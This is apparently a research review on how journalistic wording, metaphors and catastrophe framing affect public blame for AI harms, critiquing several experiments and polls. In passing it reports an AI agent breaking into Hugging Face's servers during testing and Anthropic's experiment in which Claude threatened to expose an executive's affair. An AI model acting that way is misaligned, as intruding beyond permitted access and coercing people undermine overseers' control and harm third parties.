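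Buyruk and Boroditsky (2023) found some evidence that people's judgements shape their wording in *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* Participants watched an event and described it in their own words. Those who thought the outcome was intentional more often chose verbs that presented someone as causing it. *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, by Zhou, Smith and Lee, found that wording also varied with the verdict in more than 22,000 posts on a forum where users judge whether the writer was in the wrong. So when a reporter writes that an AI "attacked" a company, the verb may reflect a judgement the reporter had already made.

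### Cars and drivers

Reports of traffic crashes are a closer parallel, because they involve a machine and a person responsible for it. In *Research*, a Rutgers University news item, Hannigan (2021) asked why we say that a car hit a person but not that a hammer did.

*From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2020) summarizes an experiment by the urban planner Tara Goddard and three colleagues, including its texts and main results. They gave each of 999 people one of three versions of a news story about a driver who kills a pedestrian. In the first, which followed the usual style of local newspapers, the pedestrian was "struck by a car". In the second, "the driver struck him with his car". The third used the same wording as the second but added that eight pedestrians had died in the city that year, three of them on the same stretch of road, which had fast traffic and too few streetlights. Readers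 of the second version blamed the victim 30 percent less than readers of the first. The added context increased support for pavements, crossings and lower speeds.

But besides changing the grammar, the second version replaced "accident" with "crash" and left out the detail that the man was wearing dark clothing. That detail invites readers to blame him, so removing it could account for much of the drop. Goddard still concluded, according to Nira (2020) in *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?*, that more careful writing "may be nothing less than an ethical imperative".

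von Schneidemesser and Caviola (2025) ran a cleaner test in Germany, *Language Matters*, with 1,537 participants. Their second version kept nearly all the facts of the first, including the claim that the driver had overlooked the pedestrian. It mainly replaced "car" with "driver", "accident" with "collision" and passive verbs with active ones. The third version dropped the claim about overlooking and added that the street had no crossing, that drivers there often broke the speed limit and that five pedestrians had died in the city that year.

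| | Usual wording | Driver-focused wording | Driver-focused wording plus context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's share of blame | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Pedestrian's share of blame | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Share for other factors | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Support for more police checks | 65.4% | 67.7% | 70.9% |
| Support for redesigning the street | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |

The new wording moved fewer than five percentage points of blame from the pedestrian to the driver and had no statistically significant effect on support for any of the policies. The context reduced the pedestrian's share of the blame by another eleven points and significantly increased support for police checks. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola also conclude that it increased support for structural changes, but the differences on both of their street-design questions could easily be due to chance.

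By analogy, readers of a news report on the Hugging Face intrusion would probably blame OpenAI more if the report mentioned that the company restarted its tests after the July crash than if it made "OpenAI" the subject of every sentence. The traffic studies can't show whether people would blame the machine itself, because neither team gave participants the option of blaming the car.

### The "Dr. AI" experiment

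Petersen and Almor did offer the machine as an answer. They recruited 157 students from psychology and linguistics classes at the University of South Carolina and analysed responses from 122, after excluding those who didn't finish or couldn't recall the story. In the story, a company called Health A.I. releases a medical chatbot, "Dr. A.I.", which recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people end up in hospital and one dies.

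Fifty-seven of the students read the agent version, in which the chatbot "tried to provide" good advice based on "what it knew" about its users, but "made an error when it recommended" the cure. Sixty-five read the instrument version, in which the chatbot "was designed to provide" advice based on "the company's data", and the bad recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." Both versions end with the families preparing to sue the company. The students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients separately, on scales up to 100, and then rated their own experience with AI.

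Petersen and Almor report that students with little AI experience held the AI more responsible in the agent version, while experienced students did not (p = 0.032 for the interaction between wording and experience). They also report that students held the company less responsible in the agent version (p = 0.036). Taken at face value, these results match what critics of the phrase "went rogue" predicted.

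The raw ratings look different. The company's average was slightly higher in the agent version (72.07 against 69.29), and the AI's averages were almost identical (49.89 and 49.14). Petersen and Almor acknowledge that they observed no differences in the averages, but consider averages uninformative here because the ratings clustered at the ends and the middle of the scale. That is a fair reason to use a statistical model that depends only on the order of the ratings, as they did, but the medians hardly differ either.

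Their effect on the company comes from a model with an interaction, in which the "main effect" doesn't mean what it seems to. Write F for the version a student read (0 or 1) and X for that student's experience with AI. The model predicts a student's tendency to give a high rating from

b₁F + b₂ log X + b₃F log X.

Changing the version therefore changes the prediction by b₁ + b₃ log X, which depends on the student. The main effect that Petersen and Almor report is b₁, the effect when log X is zero. Unless they shifted the scale, b₁ is the effect for a student at the very bottom of it, not an average over all students.

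In both the AI model and the company model, b₁ is negative and b₃ is positive, so the effect of the wording shrinks as experience rises and may then reverse. For the AI model, Petersen and Almor interpret this to mean that the agent version led novices to hold the AI more responsible, with the opposite trend among experienced students. If they coded the two versions the same way in the company model, novices who read the agent version also held the company *more* responsible, and only experienced students held it less responsible. This reading fits the raw averages, because most of the students were novices (their median experience was 10 out of 100). It also fits Petersen and Almor's remark that the company effect was stronger among experienced students. On this reading, the students who blamed the AI more did not blame the company less, so the wording did not move blame from one to the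 other.

The study also has smaller problems. The reported test statistic for the company effect, z = −2.01, corresponds to p = 0.044, not 0.036. With three outcomes tested, a simple correction would require p below about 0.017, and the interaction for the AI's responsibility doesn't meet that threshold. The versions also differ in more than grammar, since only one mentions an "error" and only the other mentions the company's data.

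Petersen and Almor had no estimate of the sample size they needed. They argue that 122 students were enough because the estimated effect had stopped changing over the last 15. But once a sample has passed a hundred, one more student can hardly change the estimate, so this stability is weak evidence that another hundred students would give the same estimate.

Experience with AI mattered more than the wording. The least experienced quarter of the students gave the AI 60 points of responsibility on average, and the most experienced quarter gave it 34. Experience may matter with robots too. Petersen and Almor cite a study in which factory workers found a robot more humanlike when they read that "Paul" waits patiently during lunch than when they read that the "UR-5" is switched to idle mode. A follow-up with technology students found no such effect, though its methods differed somewhat.

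### Hou and colleagues' five reading packets

A much larger experiment found almost no effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), Americans without a background in computer science answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The results cover the 815 of 900 participants who passed a reading test. The experiment ran between January and May 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion.

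Each participant received one of five packets at random. Two packets explained large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two explained recommendation systems such as those of Netflix and Amazon. For each technology, one packet used anthropomorphic language and the other avoided it. For example, participants given the anthropomorphic packet on language models read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while those given the other read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The edits to the recommendation packets also changed who acts, so that one described the systems strongly influencing what people buy and the other described companies using the systems to do so. The fifth packet, "Doomsday", contained unedited articles about catastrophic risks.

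To measure blame, Hou and colleagues gave participants descriptions of six harms, some small and some large, before the reading and six comparable ones after it. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. For each harm, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible.

An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect, but it can't show that there is none. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

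BF₀₁ = p(data | no effect) / p(data | some effect).

A value of 6 means that the data are six times as likely if the wording has no effect as if it has one. The inverse, BF₁₀, measures evidence for an effect. Hou and colleagues treat values above 3 as moderate evidence, values above 10 as strong, and anything between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. These are the values of BF₀₁ for seven of their thirteen outcomes:

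| Outcome | Language models | Recommendation systems | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility | 2.64 | 1.55 | 6.67 |
| Developer's responsibility | 4.91 | 3.63 | 6.36 |
| AI's responsibility | 2.82 | 4.33 | 7.32 |
| Humans losing control of AI | 1.94 | 4.88 | 7.14 |
| AI matching human teachers | 0.63 | 3.76 | 1.78 |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 3.08 | 6.09 | 7.96 |
| AI's overall effect on society | 6.64 | 5.32 | 8.21 |

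When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the other six outcomes, all about AI replacing people, had values between 3.8 and 9.2. So the combined data favoured no effect on every outcome except the one about teachers, which was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues also found no evidence that the wording's effect differed between the two technologies.

How much this rules out depends on what "some effect" means. Hou and colleagues assumed that true effects would follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of τ, and for the responsibility rankings they set τ at 0.25 of a place. When the observed difference is close to zero, the Bayes factor is roughly

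BF₀₁ ≈ √(1 + τ²/s²),

where s is the standard error of the difference. A larger assumed effect therefore makes the same data look like better evidence for no effect. For the developer's responsibility in the language-model packets, halving τ reduces BF₀₁ from 4.91 to 2.60, which is inconclusive. The formula also gives a standard error of about 0.05, so the true effect could still be around a tenth of a place in either direction. That is what would happen if one reader in ten moved the developer up or down by one place in every scenario. The experiment makes large effects on blame unlikely but leaves room for small ones, as Hou and colleagues themselves say.

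The packets were also neutral explainers rather than incident reports, and everyone later judged harms described in the same words. The experiment therefore tested whether reading about AI that "thinks" changes whom people blame for a separate event later. The candle and "Dr. AI" experiments varied the description of the harmful event itself, which is also what a headline about a rogue agent describes. Hou and colleagues' result is good evidence that everyday humanlike talk about AI doesn't quickly lead people to excuse developers, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of headlines.

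The Doomsday packet was a check that a single reading session could change people's minds, and it did. Afterwards, its 97 readers rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale, a tenth of the scale's range. The Bayes factor (BF₁₀ = 147,324) is very strong evidence that opinions changed, but it doesn't measure the size of the change. Confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points (BF₁₀ = 36.87).

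Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, without a control group. This is a real weakness for the safety testing result, because the questions before and after were different. But readers of the four neutral packets answered the same questions as the Doomsday readers, so they can serve as a rough control. Their confidence in safety testing rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points, and their view of AI's effect on society became slightly more favourable. So the Doomsday packet probably did cause both drops.

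The comparison also suggests that the alarming articles may have sustained readers' worry that humans might lose control of AI, an effect that Hou and colleagues' own test did not detect. Agreement with that idea fell in every group, presumably because the later statements were more extreme, but it fell by only 0.14 points among Doomsday readers, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points among the others.

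The Doomsday packet did not shift blame away from developers, even though it included Anthropic's strongly agentive account of an experiment in which its model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. After reading the packet, people ranked developers' responsibility almost exactly where they had before (BF₀₁ = 3.27). The evidence on the AI's own responsibility was inconclusive.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether participants picked up the language they read by having them describe a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading. Doomsday readers used more humanlike descriptions afterwards. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor of 2.67 is inconclusive by their own thresholds. They found strong evidence of no difference between the two language-model packets (BF₀₁ = 17.96).

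Research on trust has produced a similar result. Inie and colleagues (2024) tested anthropomorphic descriptions of AI systems on 954 people and, as Hou and colleagues report, found no overall effect on trust. The effect may depend on the product and the exact words. Trusting a product also differs from assigning blame after it fails, so this study adds only weak evidence about blame.

### Whom people blame when they can choose

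In both experiments, people were willing to hold an AI responsible, but they seldom held it most responsible. Petersen and Almor's students gave the company 71 points on average, the AI 49 and the patients 42. Before the reading, Hou and colleagues' participants ranked the user first, at an average of about 1.8, followed by the developer at 2.0 and the AI at 2.2.

The two studies' findings about users differ because the users did different things. The patients in the "Dr. AI" story only followed bad advice. Most users in Hou and colleagues' scenarios passed on an AI's mistakes without checking them, and one ran a disinformation campaign. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI was both developer and user, so no careless customer could share the blame.

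The way researchers ask about blame also affects the answer. If shares of blame must add up to 100 percent, as in the German crash study, or if people must rank three parties, as in Hou and colleagues' study, more blame for one party automatically means less for another. Only separate ratings, like Petersen and Almor's, can show whether people who blame the machine more actually blame the company less.

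Some organisations have openly blamed the machine. Petersen and Almor mention companies that have tried to argue that they are not legally responsible for what their AIs tell people. This scapegoating is explicit rather than implied by a subtle choice of verb, so the public can recognise and reject it, and there are signs that the public does.

In August 2026, YouGov asked people in Britain who bears the most responsibility when an AI system gains unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during internal testing. Fifty-six percent chose the company that built and deployed the system, 14 percent the individual researchers or engineers, 8 percent the government or regulators, and 7 percent the company whose systems the AI had entered. Another 14 percent didn't know. In every age group, between 55 and 58 percent chose the company that built and deployed the system.

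These shares add up to 99 percent, which leaves no room for another popular answer, so "the AI itself" was probably not an option. People who would have blamed the machine would then have had to choose somebody else or say that they didn't know. The poll shows that Britons blame the company far more than its staff, its victim or the government, but not whether they blame it more than the AI. The poll also didn't test wording, since YouGov reported no alternative version of the question.

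The poll followed weeks of headlines about rogue agents, and YouGov's article introduced the answers on prevention with a question about "rogue AI outbreaks". Even so, 64 percent of respondents wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI systems cause, and 61 percent wanted stricter government regulation of testing. Forty-two percent supported independent audits before release, and only 24 percent supported leaving the industry to regulate itself.

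## What experiments on war metaphors have found

Psychologists have tested whether calling a problem a beast, an enemy or a war changes people's fears and policy choices, on subjects including crime, climate change, fraud and COVID-19. Early experiments found striking effects, but most later ones did not.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments concern crime in an invented city called Addison. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report that began either "Crime is a wild beast preying on the city of Addison" or "Crime is a virus infecting the city of Addison". A later sentence described crime as "lurking in" or "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The statistics were the same in both versions. The students wrote down what the city should do. Among those who read that crime was a beast, 74 percent proposed enforcement, such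 as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 percent of those who read that it was a virus. The rest proposed finding the causes of crime or making social reforms, such as better schools.

Before the experiment, 28 other people had said what a city should do about a real beast or a real virus. Everyone asked about the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, while everyone asked about the virus wanted to trace its source and stop it spreading. The students apparently carried these remedies over to crime, as Lakoff and Johnson's theory of metaphor predicts. Only 3 percent of the students pointed to the metaphor when asked which part of the report had influenced them most.

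A second experiment, with 253 Americans online, changed only whether the report called crime a "beast" or a "virus", and found almost the same gap (71 against 54 percent). The word made a difference only when it described crime. When people instead gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word, the gap disappeared.

The metaphor's position seemed to matter too. In another pair of experiments, people chose which part of Addison's problem to investigate. When the metaphor was in the first sentence, 40 percent of those who read the beast version and 22 percent of those who read the virus version chose the police or the prisons. When it was in the last sentence, the figures were 31 and 36 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how readers interpret the facts that follow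 it.

None of these experiments included a comparison group that read a plain description of crime. The 18-point gap in the first experiment is between readers of two metaphors that push people in opposite directions, so it doesn't measure how far either metaphor moved people from the view they would otherwise have held. A journalist covering an AI incident usually chooses between a metaphor and a plainer word, and the effect of that choice could be much smaller.

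### The dispute over replication

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) added the missing comparison. Participants read that crime was a beast, a virus or a "problem", then ranked five policies. Half of them read a text without the original's other figurative phrases, such as "defense systems have weakened", which might have reinforced the metaphor. The first experiment was in Dutch, with 253 people, and the other three were in the United States, with 259, 252 and 1,026. The metaphor made no detectable difference to the rankings in any of the four experiments.

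In the first two experiments, people ranked the policies before and after reading, and their preference for enforcement rose whichever version they read. Steen and colleagues suggest that simply reading about crime makes people want more enforcement. A change in the question could also explain some of the shift, because the first ranking concerned the country's top ten cities and the second concerned one city where crime was rising fast.

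Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). Their argument depends largely on how one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, is classified. Both teams had counted it as enforcement. In 2011, people had rated it at 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but in 2014 a new group rated it at 37, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it as reform. They then combined 350 of Steen and colleagues' participants with 526 new ones of their own and found a small effect in the predicted direction. Under the old classification, virus readers in the same data chose enforcement more often than beast readers.

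| Experiment | Beast | Virus | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, students' own proposals | 74% | 56% | – |
| 2011, one word changed | 71% | 54% | – |
| Steen and colleagues' largest experiment, first choice from five policies | 53% | 55% | 56% |
| Combined data, neighbourhood watch counted as enforcement | 54% | 61% | – |
| Combined data, neighbourhood watch counted as reform | 34% | 30% | – |
| 2015 reply, choice between patrols and education | 61% | 53% | – |

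*Share of participants who favoured enforcement.*

The new ratings are a reasonable basis for the change, but an effect that reverses when researchers reclassify one answer is weak evidence. The result in the last row of the table is more convincing because those 521 people chose only between more street patrols and better education, and street patrols are clearly enforcement. The difference of about eight points was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.039). It suggests that the effect is real but less than half as large as the first experiment indicated.

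The reply also undermines Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2011 claim that a metaphor could divide people more than political party did. Republicans and Democrats were 22 points apart in the choice between patrols and education.

The two teams also asked for remedies differently. The original students had to think of a remedy themselves, while Steen and colleagues offered a list that might have reminded people of the alternatives. This difference matters less than it first seems to, because Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, had already found the effect with a list. Sample size better explains some of the failures. Steen and colleagues acknowledged that their first three experiments could have missed a small effect, which is why they ran the fourth. Thibodeau and Boroditsky argue that even the fourth may have been too small, since it divided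 its participants among six versions of the text.

They also object that "problem" isn't a neutral substitute for "beast", because it is less vivid as well as less metaphorical. This is a good objection if the question is whether metaphor itself causes the effect. It matters less for judging headlines, because an editor who replaces "attack" with "incident" loses the vividness too.

### Wars on climate change, fraud and the coronavirus

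*Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2017) tested the effects of military language. According to The Conversation, 3,000 Americans read a short article about US efforts to cut carbon emissions, which described either a war against climate change, a race against it or simply the issue of climate change. People who read about a war saw more urgency and risk than those who read about a race, and they said they were more willing to change their own behaviour. Those who read the plain version tended to fall in between. The advantage of "war" over plain wording was therefore smaller than its advantage over "race", and part of the gap between the two metaphors probably came from "race" making the problem seem less urgent.

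Alarm doesn't always lead to action. *The climate battle in America* (Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz, 2025) found that war metaphors alarmed Republicans but that Democrats were more likely to act. According to Lancaster University's summary, anxiety rose in both groups, and Democrats were more likely to change their attitudes.

Two Chinese experiments on telephone and online fraud found even less. In *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* (2023), people read a social media post that called loan fraud either an enemy, a virus or an issue. The first experiment analysed answers from 470 people and used a fairly long post full of matching imagery, such as attacks and weapons. The second analysed answers from 482 people and used a post about a third as long, with only one metaphorical word. Both measured how severe people thought the fraud was, how likely they thought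 they were to encounter it, how bad it made them feel, what precautions they would take, and how much priority they thought the government should give it.

The long post had no statistically significant effect on any of the five outcomes. The short one raised ratings of severity, but only among people who had no experience of such fraud, either themselves or through someone close to them. They rated the fraud's severity at 9.10 out of 11 when the post called it an enemy and 8.41 when the post called it an issue. This evidence is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that one metaphorical word can be enough, or its recommendation to use war language for banners. The test of whether experience changed the metaphor's effect fell short of significance (p = 0.071), and when researchers test five outcomes in two experiments, one positive result in a subgroup could easily be luck. Support for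 government action was already above 9 out of 11, which left little room for any wording to raise it.

Researchers studied war language during the pandemic, while leaders were using it. In one address in March 2020, Emmanuel Macron told the French six times that they were at war. Critics feared that such talk would make people more willing to accept authoritarian government. Panzeri, Di Paola and Domaneschi (2021), in *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?*, tested this on 202 Italians in June 2020. Each person read six short texts about pandemic problems, in either plain or military language, and chose three of six options after each one. Half the options were measures suited to a war, such as temporarily suspending civil liberties or letting the government decide without the opposition.

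Participants who read the military version chose an average of 3.37 warlike options out of a possible 18, while those who read the plain version chose 3.04. The difference was not significant (p = 0.25). But among readers of the military version, those further to the right politically chose more warlike options, a finding that Panzeri and colleagues treat as exploratory. The participants leaned left and many were students, so the average result may not hold for Italians in general.

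In *It's a war! It's a battle! It's a fight!*, Schnepf and Christmann (2021) expected military words to raise support for COVID-19 restrictions. Their three experiments, with 1,114 people in Germany and the United States, compared "battle" or "war" with "struggle". In Germany the choice of word made no overall difference, but Americans who read about a "struggle" against the virus thought it was spreading faster and supported curfews more than those who read about a "war". In the experiment that used "battle", Republicans who read that word thought the virus was spreading more slowly than Republicans who read "struggle" did.

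Schnepf and Christmann suspect that "war" makes people feel that the government should deal with the problem, while "struggle" reminds them of their own part in it. In a later survey of 437 people, they found that people did associate the two words with these different kinds of responsibility. But the survey couldn't show that this was why "struggle" had worked better.

War language has influenced policy opinions in at least one other case. Schnepf and Christmann describe an older experiment in which people who read about trade as a "war" supported tariffs more than people who read about it as a "two-way street". Like the crime experiments, this one compared two opposing metaphors.

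### Four people in a hundred

Because these results are so mixed, the average across many experiments is a better guide than any one of them. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 experiments with 34,783 participants. It included only experiments that compared a metaphor with plain wording, so it covers the four by Steen and colleagues but not Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2011 experiments. Burgers worked on both the failed follow-up and this analysis, but the rule makes sense for measuring what a metaphor adds.

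Brugman and colleagues measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, s:

d = (M₁ − M₀) / s.

The average effect size (d) across all the experiments was 0.11. Suppose that people's support for a policy follows a bell curve, and that 50 out of 100 readers of the plain text support it enough to vote for it. Among readers of the metaphorical text, the number would be 100 × Φ(d), where Φ(d) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d. For d = 0.11, that is about 54, or four more than among readers of the plain text.

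| Type of metaphor and outcome | d | Supporters per 100, starting from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All metaphors, all outcomes | 0.11 | 54 |
| Metaphorical words, all outcomes | 0.04 | 52 |
| Metaphorical words, effect on beliefs | 0.27 | 61 |
| Metaphorical words, effect on attitudes | 0.03 | 51 |
| Metaphorical concepts, all outcomes | 0.22 | 59 |

A metaphorical concept can shape a whole story without any figurative words. A report that covers an election as a game, for example, may concentrate on who is ahead in the polls. Such stories had larger effects than single metaphorical words did, but they often differ from the plain version in content as well as language, so the metaphor may not account for the whole effect. Cacciatore and colleagues warned about such differences in content, which are known as emphasis framing.

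The difference between beliefs and attitudes is more useful for thinking about AI incidents. Beliefs include how threatening people think something is and whom they blame, while attitudes include which policies they prefer. Metaphorical words had a noticeable effect on beliefs and almost none on attitudes. The fraud experiments fit this pattern, since the only effect they found was on judgments of severity, not on policy preferences. But only 16 of the experiments on metaphorical words measured beliefs, and the plausible range for the effect on beliefs is d = 0.06 to 0.48, or 52 to 68 people in the example above.

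Even the modest overall average may be too high if studies that find an effect are easier to publish. Studies in journals had an average effect of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for dissertations and other studies published elsewhere, though this difference could be due to chance.

### When a metaphor works, and whether AI incidents qualify

Metaphors seem to influence people most when they are unsure what to think. The fraud paper describes an experiment by Landau and colleagues in which people who read about a company's bankruptcy as a car crash blamed the chief executive more than those who read a plain account. The effect was weaker among people who felt confident that they understood bankruptcies. The experiment also shows that a vivid metaphor can direct blame towards the person in charge, though this presumably depends on the metaphor having a role for that person, as a car crash has a driver.

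The evidence that short texts work better is thin, because it comes mainly from comparing the two fraud experiments, which had different participants. Still, it makes sense that a word has more influence when readers have little other information, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky's results suggest that it also has more influence when it comes first.

People may resist a metaphor that seems exaggerated or makes a task seem hopeless. The American results on COVID-19 may be an example of the first, because surveys at the time found that Republicans were more likely to think the news overdramatised the virus. An example of the second is a study cited by Schnepf and Christmann, in which calling cancer an enemy made people less willing to take precautions such as giving up smoking. Panzeri and colleagues suggest that fear of the fight may put people off prevention.

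The first reports of an AI incident meet most of the conditions for a metaphor to influence readers. A headline is short, and readers see it before they learn the facts. Few readers have experience of AI agents breaking into a company's servers, and even experts may not know what happened on the day the news appears. The first headlines about the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, gave readers little reason to picture a company running a test.

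These conditions don't last, because more facts and rival descriptions soon appear. Someone who follows such a story for a month is more like Hou and colleagues' participants, who read several pages about AI. Legislators and investigators, who read long reports, should be less susceptible than people who see only a headline, though none of these experiments tested them.

Words such as "attack" and "escape" might have larger effects in AI news than the averages suggest, because readers may take them literally. What readers then believe about the facts could change their views on policy. Nobody who read about Addison thought that an actual beast was loose in the city, so experiments on obvious metaphors like that one can't show how large this effect would be.

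It is also unclear which policies war language about AI would lead people to support. In the crime experiments, people agreed on what to do about a beast, and the policies they supported followed from that. A person who thinks of an AI incident as an attack could want tighter control of the companies, a ban on the most capable models, or better AI for defence, which the same companies would want to sell. If the word "war" makes people look to the government, as Schnepf and Christmann suspect, it might weaken public health campaigns that depend on individual effort. But members of the public can't repair a company's sandbox, so after an AI incident the same effect could increase support for regulation.

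## What stories of escape and catastrophe do to views of AI

People who see a headline about an escaped AI already have some picture of what AI is like. Entman thought that a frame may have little effect if it matches nothing in the reader's mind, so the headline's effect may depend on that picture.

### Friendly helpers and cautionary tales

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) collected the public's metaphors for AI. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked 12,933 Americans, a sample that closely matched the population, to complete the sentence "AI is like...". They received 11,790 usable answers, used software to group them by meaning, and merged the groups into 20 types.

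The most common comparisons for AI were a tool (10 percent), a brain (10), a search engine (9), an assistant (8) and a robot (8). None of the 20 comparisons was a weapon, an enemy or a prisoner. Some people who chose the robot mentioned the Terminator, and 2 percent of answers compared AI to a lifeform that might grow beyond human control. Another 4 percent compared it to a genie or a similar magical figure, but mostly wrote about its powers rather than the difficulty of containing it.

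To measure how human AI sounded in each metaphor, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to estimate which pronoun would best replace "AI":

A = log [P("he" or "she") / P("it")].

A metaphor counted as humanlike if A was above zero. The share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34 percent over the period, as Americans increasingly compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant. A similar measure of warmth rose by 41 percent, while perceived competence fell by 8 percent. The question was about how AI works rather than what it might do, so the answers probably understate people's fears. They also predate the Hugging Face intrusion by about two years.

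News stories were gloomier, at least in North America. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 on other subjects, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two AI models summarised the moral of each article in a sentence and a few keywords. People who checked a sample rated 96 percent of one model's keywords and 82 percent of the other's as at least moderately relevant.

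Common keywords in North American coverage included "risk", "skepticism", "exploitation" and "greed". The last two are faults of people and companies, so a cautionary story about AI need not be about a rebellious machine. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American articles about AI than in those from the other regions. The gap shrank to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman controlled for how negative each article was, and they conclude that the gap mostly reflects the general negativity of North American news. This adjustment probably removes too much of the gap, because a cautionary moral helps make an article negative. Their other comparison supports the conclusion better, since about 33 percent of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 41 percent of those on other subjects.

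### What alarming messages change

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment that tested a one-sentence warning about AI on 1,936 American adults. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some then read that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity", which the researchers called the "Pandora's box" frame. Others read that AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and the rest read both sentences or neither. The researchers also randomly assigned people to see either no pictures or pictures of Siri and an Amazon speaker, two friendly robots, or film villains such as the Terminator.

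On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.41 after the warning, 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between the warning and the hopeful sentence was statistically significant, and it was small (d = 0.17). The pictures made no overall difference, but their effect depended on the text. Support was lowest (2.22) when the warning came with pictures of film villains and highest (2.70) when the hopeful sentence came with pictures of Siri and the speaker. These are the lowest and highest averages from 16 combinations with about 120 people each, so the gap between them probably overstates the effect of the pictures.

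Longer messages had larger effects. In a May 2024 survey experiment funded by Georgia State University, Americans read a definition of AI, either alone or followed by a mock news article of just over 400 words. One article described benefits for health, work, safety and education, and the other risks in the same areas. The risk article made people expect considerably worse effects from AI. The benefit article improved their expectations, but only half as much. The risk article also made people think federal regulation was more important, while the benefit article did not reduce support for it.

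| Alarming message | Outcome | Change compared with no such message | Change as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | Support for AI (0–4) | −0.09, not significant | 2% |
| Article on risks | Expected effects of AI on life (1–7) | −0.80 | 13% |
| Article on risks | Importance of federal regulation (1–7) | +0.21 | 4% |
| Five headlines about extinction | AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.25 and +0.28 in two experiments | 6–7% |

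The Georgia State experiment removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article to rush through. The article groups may therefore have contained more patient people, which could distort the figures. Comparing the two articles with each other largely avoids this problem, and their readers' expectations differed by 1.2 points. The risk article changed beliefs much more than policy views, as did the metaphors that Brugman and colleagues reviewed.

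The headlines in the last row come from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Critics of extinction warnings say these warnings draw attention away from present problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants either read nothing or read five headlines with opening paragraphs about extinction, present harms or benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

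The extinction headlines made catastrophe seem more possible, but they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, people who read them rated it 0.11 points higher, which was far from significant. People in that experiment also thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

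Hoes and Gilardi provide good evidence that readers can worry about two things at once. But extinction stories could still distract by taking up editors' space and legislators' time, and their experiment didn't measure this because it tested individual readers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, argue that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise the public, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

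### Two German experiments

In the first experiment in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026), 862 people in Germany read an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Some articles emphasised progress, and others emphasised uncertainty, possible harm and accountability. Each article also described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, described it as precise and objective, or did neither. Readers rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

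Silva Luna and colleagues report that emphasising progress raised trust by 0.43 points. As in the "Dr. AI" study, this "main effect" applies only to readers whose article described the chatbot as neither warm nor precise. The estimates below, calculated by adding up the model's coefficients, show how much higher trust was for each version than among people who read the risk article with neither description.

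| | Neither description | Warm and empathetic | Precise and objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk article | 0 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Progress article | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

The risk article lowered trust only when it contained no flattering description of the chatbot. With either description, trust was almost the same whether the article emphasised risk or progress. This suggests that a frightening story has less effect when it also gives readers a reason for confidence. But the experiment doesn't fully separate content from wording, because calling a chatbot "precise" is a claim about its quality.

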